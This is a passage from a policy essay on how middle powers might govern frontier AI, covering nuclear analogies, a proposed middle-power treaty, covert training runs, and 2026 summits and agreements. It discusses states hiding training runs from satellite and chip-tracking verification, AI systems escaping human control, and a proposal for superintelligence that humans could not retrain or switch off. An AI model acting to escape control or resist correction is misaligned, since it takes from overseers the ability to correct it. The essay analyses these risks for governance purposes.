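| Supply chain | Many countries have uranium | A few companies make the essential parts of advanced chips | Easier |
| Ageing | Plutonium lasts for thousands of years | Chips wear out or become outdated within years | Easier |

Private developers are easier to control because they have to obey the law wherever they do business. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that even governments with no leading AI company can impose billion-dollar fines on Google. They warn that this advantage may disappear if governments take over AI development.

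Governments may also find inspections harder to accept. An inspector can count missiles without making them less effective, but a hacking tool loses most of its value once a rival knows how it works.

The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is probably that the compute needed for a dangerous model falls over time. A state with too little compute today may have enough in five years without buying more chips, whereas a state that lacks the material for a bomb will still lack it unless it makes or acquires some.

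### Would more AI powers make war less likely?

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that it could make war less likely if it happened slowly. He reasoned that a small arsenal would make both sides cautious, because even a few bombs that survived an attack could destroy the enemy's cities. Scott Sagan, who published a book with Waltz in 1995 setting out their debate, argued that the military organisations that handle the weapons follow rigid routines, hide their mistakes and sometimes favour striking first. A new nuclear state might have an accident or leave its weapons so exposed that an enemy is tempted to attack. India and Pakistan provide evidence for both sides. Sagan's view is supported by the war they fought in 1999, after both had tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, though they kept it small,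 as Waltz's argument would suggest.

Waltz's argument applies poorly to AI. Deterrence works when a state knows what its enemy can do and expects punishment if it attacks. But a state can hide what its AI can do, and the victim of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may not know whom to punish. Copied weights can also reach groups that have no cities to threaten. Deterrence can't directly prevent loss of control, because nobody chooses it. Waltz's argument is most convincing for a small state that uses AI to defend itself against coercion.

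Sagan's argument applies much better because it is about accidents and secrecy. Suppose each state with a sufficiently dangerous AI system has a 0.5 percent chance of losing control of it in any year. With *n* such states, the chance of at least one accident in ten years is:

*1 − 0.995¹⁰ⁿ*

This is 14 percent for three states and 39 percent for ten. The calculation assumes that newcomers are exactly as careful as the leaders and that their accidents are unrelated. It also applies only to states with systems that could escape control, which few smaller states could build today.

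Hendrycks and colleagues apply something like Waltz's reasoning to the superpowers and something like Sagan's to everyone else. But the superpowers' organisations are fallible too. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) report in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A government that expected sabotage could easily mistake ordinary faults like these for an attack.

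### Other ways to control AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare many forms of governance and conclude that only four might control military AI. National safety standards and voluntary rules among scientists would help with other risks, but governments would ignore them if they expected AI to change the balance of power.

| Option | What happens to smaller states | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
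| A club modelled on the nuclear treaty | They give up dangerous AI and share its benefits | Club members can keep racing |
| Verified limits for everyone | They accept the same kind of limits as the leaders | Major powers may refuse inspections |
| One international project with a monopoly | They have a say in running it | A group of states could take it over |
| Dominance by whoever gets far enough ahead | They depend on the winner | The winner may abuse its power |

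Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the club the most feasible international agreement because it has a strong precedent and lets the major powers keep what they have. Like export controls, it can also work without the consent of the countries it excludes. The club would be enough only if the danger levelled off as AI improved. Nuclear powers eventually had enough warheads that more would add little, but a better AI system may always be worth some extra risk. Partial controls could backfire, because a threatened state with too little compute may cut safety work to save compute.

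They found no clear case of major powers giving up a powerful weapon they could not replace. The Biological Weapons Convention is not a clear exception, because its members already had nuclear weapons or thought biological ones were of little use, and it did not include inspections. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences that did not work well, and the United States left that treaty once better defences seemed possible.

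The idea of a monopoly dates from 1946, when an American government committee proposed that an international body own the world's uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. The committee thought inspections alone would fail because national rivalries would undermine them. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union did not trust the United States. An AI monopoly might need less intrusive inspections than verified limits would, since nobody outside the project could legally have the necessary chips.

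### Sharing technology with a laggard

A leader could also give a weaker competitor technology in exchange for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* models such a deal mathematically between two states. In the model, research produces useful discoveries at random, sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides, and may eventually lead to an AI breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage. Under the deal, the weaker state stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the weaker state an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

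When the breakthrough is valuable enough, the deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it would rather try to overtake the leader, and if it is three behind, the leader is no longer worried enough to share. A leader may still share with a very distant laggard if it fears that the laggard will cause an accident.

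Sharing technology with the laggard can work where paying it to stay out of the race fails. If the leader only pays, the gap grows until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it starts racing before it falls too far behind. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race. In some versions of the model, the deal holds even when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, because the laggard would gain too little from that research for cheating to be worthwhile.

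South Korea is a more plausible partner for such a deal than North Korea. It could promise not to train models above a certain size in exchange for guaranteed access to the best American ones, which would also reduce its fear of losing access. North Korea's 1994 agreement was a similar exchange, and it broke down in ways the model would predict, as one side delivered late and the other apparently worked in secret. The offer is weaker now that a laggard can download published Chinese models that are only months behind, so a leader would need to offer its newest models, chips or military protection.

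### Could a smaller state hide a training run?

Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. That is probably right for the largest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that size or smaller are harder to tell apart from ordinary industrial buildings. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform this many operations in 180 days:

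*10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400 ≈ 6 × 10²⁵*

This is about an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4. But the compute needed to match Grok 4 is falling, and the table uses the earlier estimate that better methods cut it by a factor of 3.2 each year.

| Years after Grok 4's release | H100s needed for a 180-day run | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 81,000 | 81 megawatts |
| 1 | 25,000 | 25 megawatts |
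| 2 | 7,900 | 8 megawatts |
| 3 | 2,500 | 2.5 megawatts |

On these assumptions, a state could hide a training run that matched Grok 4 from about the middle of 2027. A model that took ten times as much compute would stay detectable for about two years longer. If the required compute falls 20-fold a year, which is one estimate in the literature, hiding a run that matched Grok 4 became possible within a year of Grok 4's release. A state could also run fewer chips for longer or divide them among several buildings, though connecting distant sites would slow the training.

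A hidden training run of this size would be pointless today, because anyone can download a better model than Grok 4. It would matter more if the leaders agreed to stop at some level and also stopped publishing weights. A smaller state could then secretly reach that limit and pass it.

North Korea could power such a site with about 0.3 percent of its electricity. The site would need 10,000 H100s, equal to 0.6 to 3.4 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China through 2025. It would still be hard to find that many chips and engineers who could manage the run. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory should keep working as the threshold falls, because so few companies make them. Chips already in circulation are the larger problem. Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to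 a particular company.

A state could put its data centre underground or underwater. Teague and colleagues studied an underwater run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. They found that power and cooling would be manageable, but that technicians would constantly need to reconnect cables and replace parts by hand. Satellites probably could not see the heat in deep or rough water, but they might spot the shipyards and cable-laying ships during construction. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory more likely, and North Korea has decades of experience with military tunnels.

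The UAE or South Korea would find it easier to use a declared data centre and lie about what it is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that satellites probably can't tell AI data centres from other kinds, let alone see what a chip is computing. Inspectors would need access to the chips or to the company that operates them. Weijers, Veld and Baker estimate that American companies operate 48 percent of data centre projects outside the United States, by investment value, so the US government could demand information about many of them without the host country's help.

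*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers as another source of information, because a data centre involves many researchers, technicians and suppliers. This would work much better in South Korea, with its free press, than in North Korea, where an informant could face execution.

Detection must also come early enough for other governments to act. They had fourteen years to respond to North Korea's hidden plutonium but would have only months to stop a training run. Once smaller runs become impossible to find, chip tracking may mostly give governments time to prepare the kinds of defences Toner recommends.

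### The fairness objection

Many governments would object that the leading AI countries want to forbid others from doing what they do themselves. Countries without nuclear weapons made the same complaint in the 1960s, and the nuclear powers still have not disarmed. The complaint is stronger for AI because most countries can prosper without nuclear weapons, whereas AI may affect almost every part of their economies. The United States and China would also profit from selling access to technology that others are forbidden to build, and their own race to develop AI may be more dangerous than any smaller programme.

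Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that countries outside the club could use advanced AI through the internet without having the weights. They accept that this would still leave two classes of states. Such access is also easy to withdraw, as foreign users of Anthropic's models learned in June 2026. A stronger reply is that smaller states benefit when their neighbours accept the same limits. For example, if Japan has no nuclear weapons, South Korea is safer and does not need to build its own in response. But this benefit depends on neighbours keeping their promises, so it does little to reassure South Korea about North Korea.

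A narrow ban would be easier to defend than a broad one. A rule against publishing models that help people make pathogens would take little away from hospitals or factories, and it would bind American and Chinese companies too. A ban on training any large model would deprive smaller states of much more, and they would have good reason to refuse it unless the leading AI states accepted inspections and limits of their own.

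### What the United States and China have agreed to discuss

Any such system would need both the United States and China, which have only begun to talk. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with the next meeting due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, but the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". "Super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the term does not limit the dialogue to systems that surpass people.

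The quoted commitments do not mention chip tracking, published weights or AI in other countries. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The incident channel could still help if a smaller state's hackers caused damage and one leader blamed the other, but only if officials answered quickly and believed what they heard.

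The nuclear treaty also grew out of talks between two rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the treaty opened for signature. By then, both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China has not yet shown the same interest in stopping the spread of AI.

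## A proposal for middle powers to act together

The United States and China have barely begun to discuss AI risks, so some researchers want other countries to make them act. In 2025 the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI proposed a treaty through which middle powers would stop anyone from building superintelligence. The proposal builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that middle powers acting alone can't stop the superpowers.

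### How the treaty would work

Members would give up work on superintelligence and let inspectors check that they had. The treaty leaves the details of inspection to a separate system, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty itself is meant to pressure countries that refuse to join.

The first kind of pressure is trade. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent, since it bars members from selling certain chemicals to non-members.

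A country that continued dangerous AI research would face growing penalties, from tighter export controls and targeted sanctions to a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would specify in advance the penalty for each kind of research. All members would act together, so that the target could not easily retaliate against just one. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an imminent armed attack and could claim a right of self-defence.

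These measures would take effect only once the members accounted for at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Until then, countries could sign without angering a superpower. As more countries joined, those that stayed out would be at a greater disadvantage. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have little choice but to join too.

### Which countries could start it

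The threshold makes it unnecessary to decide which states count as middle powers, a term whose definition is still disputed, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Reaching 20 percent of world GDP is fairly easy, since the European Union and Britain together have about 21 percent. However, they have only 6 percent of the world's people.

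The European Union and India alone would pass both tests, with roughly 22 percent of world GDP and 23 percent of the world's people. Without India or China, a coalition of the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would have 30 percent of GDP but only 9 percent of people, so it would need to add a group of countries like Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Bangladesh to pass the population test. The treaty therefore depends heavily on India, which *Brokerage in the Black Box* uses as an example of a state that avoids committing to either side.

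### What the coalition could withhold

The coalition's best leverage is over the chip supply. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea make chips and equipment that the leaders in AI can't quickly replace. Taiwan is unlikely to join, because it relies on American support against China. A Dutch ban on exporting new chipmaking machines would work slowly, because existing factories already have theirs, but a South Korean ban on memory exports would hurt within months.

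Suppose an embargo completely stopped the growth of the leaders' computing power. By the estimates used earlier, the compute in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and better methods multiply its effect by 3.2. With no new chips, only the second factor would remain:

*three years with new chips: 16³ ≈ 4,100-fold growth in effective compute*

*three years without them: 3.2³ ≈ 33-fold*

The leaders would need about seven years to make three years' progress, but this estimate assumes that they could not move chips from serving customers to training. They would also use the time to build their own supply chains, which might take only a few years. But a shortage of chips for experiments could also slow the discovery of better methods.

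The embargo would hurt the United States more than China, which already can't legally buy the best chips or chipmaking machines. If the embargo brought China closer to the American frontier, it could make the race more dangerous for a while. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone can see the ranking, a smaller gap between the top two teams leads to less safety.

The coalition's market gives it less leverage. The United States exports goods and services worth about 11 percent of its GDP. If those exports were spread across foreign economies in proportion to their size, a coalition with 20 percent of world GDP would buy about 27 percent of them. Complete isolation would then cost American exporters sales worth about 3 percent of US GDP a year.

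A government that expects to win the race might accept that. Let *C* be the cost of the penalties, *V* the value of winning and *p* the chance of winning. The government does better by continuing when:

*p × V > C*

Five years of isolation would cost 15 percent of one year's GDP. If winning were worth only one year's GDP, the government would continue whenever it thought its chance of winning was above 15 percent. Conjecture and ControlAI accept that economic pressure may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is near, so they want countries to act early.

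The last resort, self-defence, is hard to believe. Canada, for example, would not bomb American data centres. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but a nuclear threat against dangerous research would be vague, because such research is hard to define, and neither country could carry out the threat gradually. If a superpower did believe it, a misunderstanding about a training run could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent.

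### Retaliation, defection and members' own projects

The United States could deal with the coalition's members separately, offering one better terms and threatening another with the loss of military protection. South Korea is especially exposed, because it hosts American troops and sold about 38 percent of its exports to the United States and China in 2024.

The embargo might survive some defections. Making a leading AI chip requires both advanced memory and Dutch machines, so withholding either would eventually be enough for the embargo to work. But this also gives each supplier a reason to keep selling and let the other bear the cost. The treaty could punish members that leave, although a harsh penalty would make countries more reluctant to join.

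In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls the plan "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and thinks the rewards for defecting would be too great. The EU's experience with its own AI law supports this. The EU has delayed enforcement several times, and Leicht expects Washington to help American developers avoid rules they find burdensome. Governments that hesitate to enforce ordinary regulation against American companies seem unlikely to embargo the United States.

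Members would also have to give up projects they are now expanding. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By the earlier estimates, Motif 3 and K-EXAONE 2.0 both passed that limit, so South Korea would have to stop work on models of their size as well as its planned frontier project. European companies are also moving toward more AI development. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reports an early December agreement with the stated aim to "win the AI race".

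This sacrifice is smaller than it seems for a country with no realistic chance of reaching the frontier, and existing AI would still be available. But a government that expected the treaty to collapse would want to keep its engineers and chips ready, and its neighbours might then suspect it of cheating.

If the treaty worked, it would reduce global risk more than any other strategy for middle powers, because it would stop the countries leading the AI race as well as those behind them. A failed attempt could leave the world worse off, with broken alliances and a closer race.

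### Three other strategies

Leicht thinks middle powers can't control how the United States and China develop AI and should look after their own interests. He says it would be "economically suicidal" for them to use their position in the chip supply chain to halt AI development. He sees the UAE's stake in the American-led supply chain as a more practical model. Leicht also wants middle powers to prepare for AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and sees Europe's rearmament as a chance to fund defensive technology.

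Better defences would lower the risk from misuse wherever the dangerous model came from. Prosperous and secure middle powers would also have less reason to start conflicts or sabotage the supply chain in desperation. But the strategy would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of an American or Chinese company losing control of its AI, and giving middle powers a bigger stake in the supply chain would probably help those companies go faster. Leicht replies that foreign attempts to restrain the United States backfire anyway, because they make Americans more suspicious of AI safety.

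Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends that middle powers bargain harder. They would support the United States against China in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, on the same commercial terms as American companies. They would also host data centres, invest in the leading developers and keep the option of turning to China if the United States refused. Forethought does not recommend that they build frontier models, because catching up looks too hard.

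To protect the bargain, allies with nuclear weapons would keep enough of them to retaliate after an attack. Later, allies would also get "kill switches", which could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew the allies' access. This could deter a betrayal, but any of several governments could then start a major crisis by mistake. When Anthropic suspended two of its models in June 2026, an ally with a kill switch might have had to decide within days whether the suspension broke the deal.

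Forethought's second stage is to have superintelligence designed to refuse to attack middle powers. This would bind the United States only if Americans could not retrain the AI or switch it off. Forethought admits that this would mean an irrevocable transfer of power to AI, which is close to the loss of control that safety researchers are trying to prevent.

The proposal could raise or lower global risk. Forethought argues that strong middle powers would stop the world from depending on one country's political system and could press for a slowdown. It also warns that more independent powers could mean more wars, more racing and weaker control over biological weapons. Carrying out the threat to supply China would narrow the American lead, which is also the problem with the embargo.

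Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues for sovereign AI strategies, but it does not expect every country to build everything itself. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share projects with other countries, or buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Japan takes the last approach, combining American models and chips with its own Japanese-language models.

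Most of these choices add little direct risk because they do not create another frontier developer, but shared projects could. Countries other than the United States and China have about 18 percent of the AI compute added since 2022. American companies operate roughly half of the data centre projects outside the United States, by investment value. If the same is true of compute, the rest of the world controls about 9 percent, almost as much as the 10 percent in China.

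*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries develop advanced AI together. A joint project could become a serious third competitor, which South Korea alone could not. Judging by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, such a project could make other developers more careful if it put safety first. If its members mainly wanted to win, it would probably make the race worse.

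### What the limits on Claude Mythos did

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 showed how differently governments respond when they can't get the best AI. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says Anthropic gave the model to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations it did not name. American agencies also had access. Anthropic did not release it to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

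Britain's AISI was one of the few foreign bodies with access, and it published test results that month. Anthropic offered the European Union access after talks. OpenAI also restricted its cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, but decided to let the European Commission use it. Most other governments and central banks had access to neither model.

South Korea's planned frontier project is the clearest case of limited access leading a state to build its own AI, although the country wanted its own models before Mythos existed. Britain and the EU made more progress through talks, probably because Britain had expert testers and the EU had a large market and an AI law. A country with none of these advantages has more reason to build a model or download a Chinese one.

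Anthropic had good reasons to keep Mythos away from criminals. It could have reduced the side effects of restricting the model by giving more foreign defenders access through its own servers, without handing over the weights. But those defenders would still have been subject to the American government's ban on foreign users in June, which also covered Fable 5, a model that Persuasion, an American magazine, describes as a scaled-back version of Mythos. Allies who want guaranteed access therefore need promises from both the American government and Anthropic.

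Chatham House thinks the shock also gave middle powers a rare chance to cooperate. It suggests they share information about threats, form cross-border response teams, and negotiate with AI companies as a group. This would help them defend themselves without any new frontier model.

### What governments have agreed so far

Existing cooperation is far milder than the proposed treaty. One example is a network of national AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024 and now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests, but they can't stop a company from releasing a model.

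In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They wanted the safety measures to be binding, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), but the call itself did not create any.

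The Paris Call followed on November 9. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), an early report, counted six countries and ten companies. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each, adding Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The nine countries have about 14 percent of world GDP and 4 percent of the world's population, so they would meet neither threshold for the middle-power treaty.

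Signatories of the Paris Call promise a common framework for testing models, faster warnings about serious incidents and safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers also commit to being able to shut down their models, including during training, but agree to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration acknowledges the danger of people stripping safeguards from open-weight models but does not ban publishing any. It sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth.

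Britain wants a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, says Britain is presenting itself as an honest broker. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, says AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and offer its expertise to other countries.

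UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states at a summit in Barbados on November 23 to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic amount of computing power. A shared pool could be easier to monitor than many national data centres, and it might weaken the case for building national ones.

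| Initiative | Members | Main duties | Who is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network of AI institutes | Includes the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and South Korea | Share test methods and run joint tests | China, North Korea |
| Paris Call | Nine countries and nine companies | Test models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | The United States, China, South Korea, Google, Meta |
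| Manchester Compact | None yet; planned for the G20 | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks, beneficial use | North Korea and the UAE are not G20 members |
| UN framework | None yet; open to all UN members | Common standards and independent oversight | No text to sign yet |

A wider membership will make it harder to agree on anything strict. The G20 includes both superpowers, so the Manchester Compact could bind the countries that matter most, but either could refuse. The United States has so far preferred voluntary measures. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) mentions an agreement, based mainly on self-regulation, that Donald Trump reached with technology executives in September. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris talks, but the United States did not sign.

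### South Korea as a broker

A middle power can also influence the superpowers by doing something both find useful. *Brokerage in the Black Box* starts from the fact that even developers can't fully explain how their models reach an answer. Governments handle a similar problem with new medicines, which they approve after trials and then monitor, even when nobody knows exactly how the drugs work. If neither superpower trusts the other's tests, a technically skilled third country could test the models of both.

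South Korea has some of what this would require, including a safety institute and experienced engineers. It also hosted the 2024 summit whose safety commitments the Paris Call cites as groundwork. But it hosts American troops and sells memory for American AI chips, so China may not see it as neutral. It will also own a stake in its frontier project, so it would be judging its own project's competitors. It could reduce that conflict of interest by giving its institute legal independence from the science ministry.

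Access would be uneven too. South Korea can download and test published Chinese models without permission, but it needs consent to test closed American ones thoroughly. If it could inspect only the Chinese side, it would be of little use to China as a broker.

Cooperation could start with something narrow. At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). South Korea could offer to test whether American and Chinese models refuse requests for help developing these weapons. This would require much less trust than inspecting a secret training run.

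Other countries may be better than South Korea at carrying messages in a crisis. Chatham House suggests Switzerland, Singapore and Britain as hosts for private channels, which would matter most if talks between the United States and China stalled. South Korea would be a poor mediator in a crisis involving the North, the case it knows best, because it would have a direct interest.

### A state that stays outside

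The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence can work without every country. If the members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, they can deter, detect and, if necessary, disrupt a project elsewhere. This argument applies well to North Korea, which has too few modern chips to train a frontier model and can't make its own.

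Economic penalties would add little. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, and almost all of its legal trade is with China, so a coalition without China has hardly anything left to withhold. Checks on cloud customers and chip resellers would be more useful, but they would not stop North Korea from running models it has already downloaded.

The self-defence clause would be dangerous if applied to North Korea. Kim Jong Un could mistake an attack on a data centre for the start of an attack on his command, and North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike if his command is attacked. Hacking the data centre would be safer than bombing it, but any attack would make sense only if the AI project were more dangerous than the war the attack might start. That is very unlikely while North Korea remains so far behind the frontier of AI development.

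North Korea is a member of the UN, so diplomats could raise AI there even while Pyongyang ignores Seoul's calls. A promise not to build superintelligence would require no sacrifice from North Korea and change nothing for now. It would be more useful to ask it to promise that only humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Guterres told the Security Council in November that this must be the rule (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). China, which agreed to the rule with the United States in 2024, could press North Korea to accept it.
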